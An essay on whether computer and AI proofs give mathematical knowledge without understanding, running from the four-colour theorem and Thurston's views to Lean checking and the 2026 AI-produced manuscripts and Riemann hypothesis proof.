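Appel and Haken announced their computer proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976, and nobody has since found a proof that people can check by hand. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer proof had changed what mathematical knowledge is, because our knowledge of the theorem is partly experimental. Anyone who believes the theorem because of the computer relies on the claim that carefully written programs reliably give true outputs. Pure reasoning cannot establish that claim, because it is about a piece of equipment.

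Duede and Davey reject this conclusion, following the philosopher Tyler Burge. They think the computer can give us *a priori* knowledge, which rests on reasoning rather than observation or experiment. Burge compares the computer to memory. Halfway through a long proof, a mathematician may remember proving a step that morning. She can use the step without testing whether her memory is reliable, and her paper will not mention her memory. Her knowledge rests on the reasoning she remembers. In the same way, Appel and Haken's knowledge rests on reasoning that the computer did for them, by a method they fully understood. If they had discovered that the computer was faulty, they would have had to withdraw the claim, just as the mathematician would if she found she had misremembered.

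The argument does not extend to neural networks. Duede and Davey imagine a network that has never been wrong about whether four colours are enough for a graph, and that classifies all 1,834 graphs on Appel and Haken's list as four-colourable. Since nobody knows what method the network uses, it cannot be doing our reasoning for us. Its record gives us good grounds to believe the theorem, but they are the same kind we would have for believing a genius who is usually right and whose explanations nobody can follow. Duede and Davey do not count this as mathematical knowledge, though a reliabilist might.

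A network can still lead to such knowledge if people can check what it produces. Researchers used a language model to search for large *cap sets*, sets of points in which no three add up to zero. Each point is a list of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, added modulo 3. With lists of length 2, the points 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set because no three of them add up to 00. For length 8, the largest known cap set had 496 points until the model wrote a program that produced one with 512. Mathematicians could confirm the result without knowing how the model arrived at its program.

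### Thurston on what proofs are for

In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston wrote that the controversy over the four-colour theorem arose mainly because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know the result, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. He thought that mathematicians' real task is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is one way of doing so.

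Thurston had learned this from experience. Early in his career he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. His published proofs did little to convey how he thought about the subject. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field, and people were advising students to avoid it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He did not believe the field was finished. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining how he thought, and many others joined in.

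His proofs were correct, and a person had written them. A flood of results can therefore discourage understanding even when no machine is involved.

### What Lean can check

A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one mechanically. For example, suppose we build the whole numbers from 0 with an operation called "next", so that 1 is next(0) and 2 is next(1). Two rules define addition: a + 0 = a, and a + next(b) = next(a + b). A formal proof that 2 + 2 = 4 then goes

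2 + next(1) = next(2 + 1) = next(2 + next(0)) = next(next(2 + 0)) = next(next(2)) = 4

and each step uses one rule or definition. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005. Many mathematicians now write formal proofs in Lean, a programming language with a proof checker, and build on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems.

Duede and Davey argue that such a checker removes the obstacle they found with neural networks. Even if an opaque network produced the proof, and the proof is too long for any human to read, the checker checks it as a person would, by rules that people understand. We can then know a priori that a correct proof exists, and so that the theorem is true. Tymoczko could reply that mathematicians often run a second checker in case the first has a fault, which looks a lot like repeating an experiment. Duede and Davey would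 say that these tests only establish that the checker works, and that our reason for believing the theorem is still the proof. On either view, we can know that a theorem is true without understanding why.

Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement written in the file, but someone still has to check that the statement is the right one. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a programmer accidentally defined "prime" to include every odd number, the proof would be trivial, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but Goldbach's conjecture would remain unproved. Checking the statement is usually far less work than checking the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten results that OpenAI released with Lean proofs in August 2026. A reader could check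 the formal statements without going through all 249 pages of the written version.

A Lean proof may also differ from the paper that comes with it. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the argument in the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A reader who studies the paper to learn why the theorem is true may be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

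### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing on average. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the results include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question in computer science, and a claimed solution to a problem about operator algebras from the 1940s.

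The next day, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof. Lean had checked 300 main results among the remaining 719 manuscripts, or about 42%, as Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that about a third of the results have formal proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors that may be serious. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports.

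Mathematicians have had mixed success in learning from the manuscripts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that some were AI rubbish that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed it to him. A colleague of Melissa Lee, at Monash University, could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. But Michael Douglas of Harvard welcomed the release as the start of a new era.

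The number theorist Dongryul Kim has used one of the results, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, without understanding it. The conjecture is a famous problem about shapes defined by polynomial equations. Kim told the Financial Times that the proof had spared him several technical difficulties in his own work, but that he did not know whether anyone understood it. Nobody had finished checking it either, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of the interview. If the proof is wrong, any of Kim's work that relies on it may be wrong too.

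Constantin Kogler, a young researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, got further. On 27 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found a proof of a conjecture in his field, and he and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting it. Bañuelos (2026), in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, describes how Kogler then learned at a party that OpenAI had just published its own proof of the same conjecture. Kogler posted his paper four hours later and says it is much better than OpenAI's.

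Kogler's case shows that an expert can understand a machine's proof even when it is hard to read. If every one of the 372 families took two people ten days, a single pair would need about ten years, but 372 pairs could finish in ten days. The real work won't divide so evenly, because some of the proofs must be much harder than Kogler's, and for some problems only a handful of people in the world may know the background.

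People may also lose the desire to learn what machines find. The mathematician Terence Tao compares a published solution to a film spoiler, because nobody can explore a problem in the same way after learning that a solution exists. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine says that amateurs have used his method to get results from AI models without understanding those results, and that he feels pressure to publish before somebody overtakes him. The mathematicians who left foliations in the 1970s probably felt something similar.

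There are some signs that machine results can stimulate human work instead. In May 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the disproof has already inspired further mathematics. OpenAI is not a neutral judge, but mathematicians can check its claim by reading the later papers.

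Secrecy can also prevent people from learning what machines find, whether or not they could understand it. In October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

### A proof before an explanation

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a precise claim about how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that the release consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper.

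The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the proof the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. Separate tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. If Duede and Davey are right, people now know a priori that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Yet no human fully understands the proof, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard observed in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

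People understand parts of it. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics with a tool from calculus, but that tool fails for whole numbers. By Alpöge's account, his own idea was to use a sequence of transformations in its place, and Claude's part was to determine the length the sequence needed. He admits he is not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument and that his account of them "might make zero sense". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly.

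The length of the code is a poor guide to whether he will succeed. In September Anthropic's AI agents produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem of some 13 million lines, and specialists already understood the theorem from the human proof. Formal proofs are long partly because they spell out steps that a mathematician would skip. Human proofs can also be too long for one person to understand. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, took mathematicians tens of thousands of pages, and Quanta Magazine reports that no human had fully understood it when the company Axiom Math formalised it in autumn 2026. Axiom says it found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 of the published papers.

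A formal proof also gives a reason to doubt that the Riemann argument is closed to us in McGinn's sense. Alpöge's code depends directly only on Mathlib, so every new concept in it is defined, step by step, from concepts mathematicians already use. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures people built. But the definitions do not guarantee that anyone will see why the new concepts are the right ones, or find a version of the argument short enough to keep in mind. Fifty years after Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem, mathematicians are still looking for a proof of it that short.
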